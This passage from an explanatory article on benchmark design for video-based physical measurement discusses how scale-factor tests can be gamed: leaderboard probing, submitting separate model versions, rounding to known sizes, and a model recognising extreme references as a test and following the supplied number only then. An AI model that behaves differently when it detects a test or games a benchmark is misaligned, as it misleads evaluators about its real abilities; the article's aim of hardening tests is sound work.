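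Withholding the answers doesn't prevent models from being trained for a high slope, because that training requires no answer key. Secrecy does give accuracy scores some protection, and the organizers of the QuantiPhy competition plan to keep the test answers hidden permanently so that the benchmark stays useful. But anyone who can submit repeatedly to a leaderboard can learn something about the hidden answers by changing a few predictions and comparing the scores. Bean and colleagues point out that a popular benchmark can become less useful even if everyone acts in good faith, because researchers keep the methods that happen to score well on it.

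Hidden scale factors help detect a model that has memorized the published ones, but not one that has learned to scale its answers in general. After EquiSD training at five factors, the slope on sliding blocks was 0.94 at those factors and 0.96 at six others. On QuantiPhy, the slopes were 0.57 and 0.65.

A model could also treat extreme references as a sign that it is being tested, and follow the supplied number only then. Some of the hidden factors should therefore be close to 1. For example, a car length given as 3.8 m instead of 5.67 m looks ordinary. Such factors give noisy slopes on single questions, but averaging over many questions reduces the noise. If single answers scatter by a factor of 1.7, asking all 200 questions at factors of 2/3 and 3/2 would determine the average slope to within about 0.13.

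Checks have become targets before, as with VQA-CP, a test with questions about images, meant to catch models that rely on common answers. Its designers arranged the data so that if "yes" was the usual answer to a type of question in training, "no" was usual in the test. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found that most methods developed for VQA-CP exploited this known reversal, on purpose or by accident. Many researchers had also used the test set to choose between versions of their models. A program that picked random answers, favouring those that were rare in training, got 83% of the yes/no questions right, compared with 73% for the best published method in the comparison. The program got only 55% on ordinary questions held out from the training data.

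The paper recommends testing the same trained model on ordinary and altered data, because many researchers had trained a separate copy for each. For video measurement, one model with one set of instructions must answer the original, rescaled and paired questions. Otherwise a team could submit one version for the accuracy ranking, which uses typical sizes, and another for the slope, which multiplies ratios.

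Paired videos are harder to game, since a model can pass only by using information from the picture. But the 200-question design uses evenly spaced sizes, which a model could exploit. If it knew the ten possible sizes of a box, it could make a rough measurement and round it to the nearest one. The designers should shift each size by a random amount and keep the exact values secret.

Testing with hidden factors also requires access to the model, because a file of answers can't show how the model would have answered a different question. The organizers of the QuantiPhy competition could have run the top teams' models on the altered questions when they asked those teams for code. For every round, they could also use simulated scenes to generate new videos, references and factors, and rerun an older model to check whether the new questions are equally hard.
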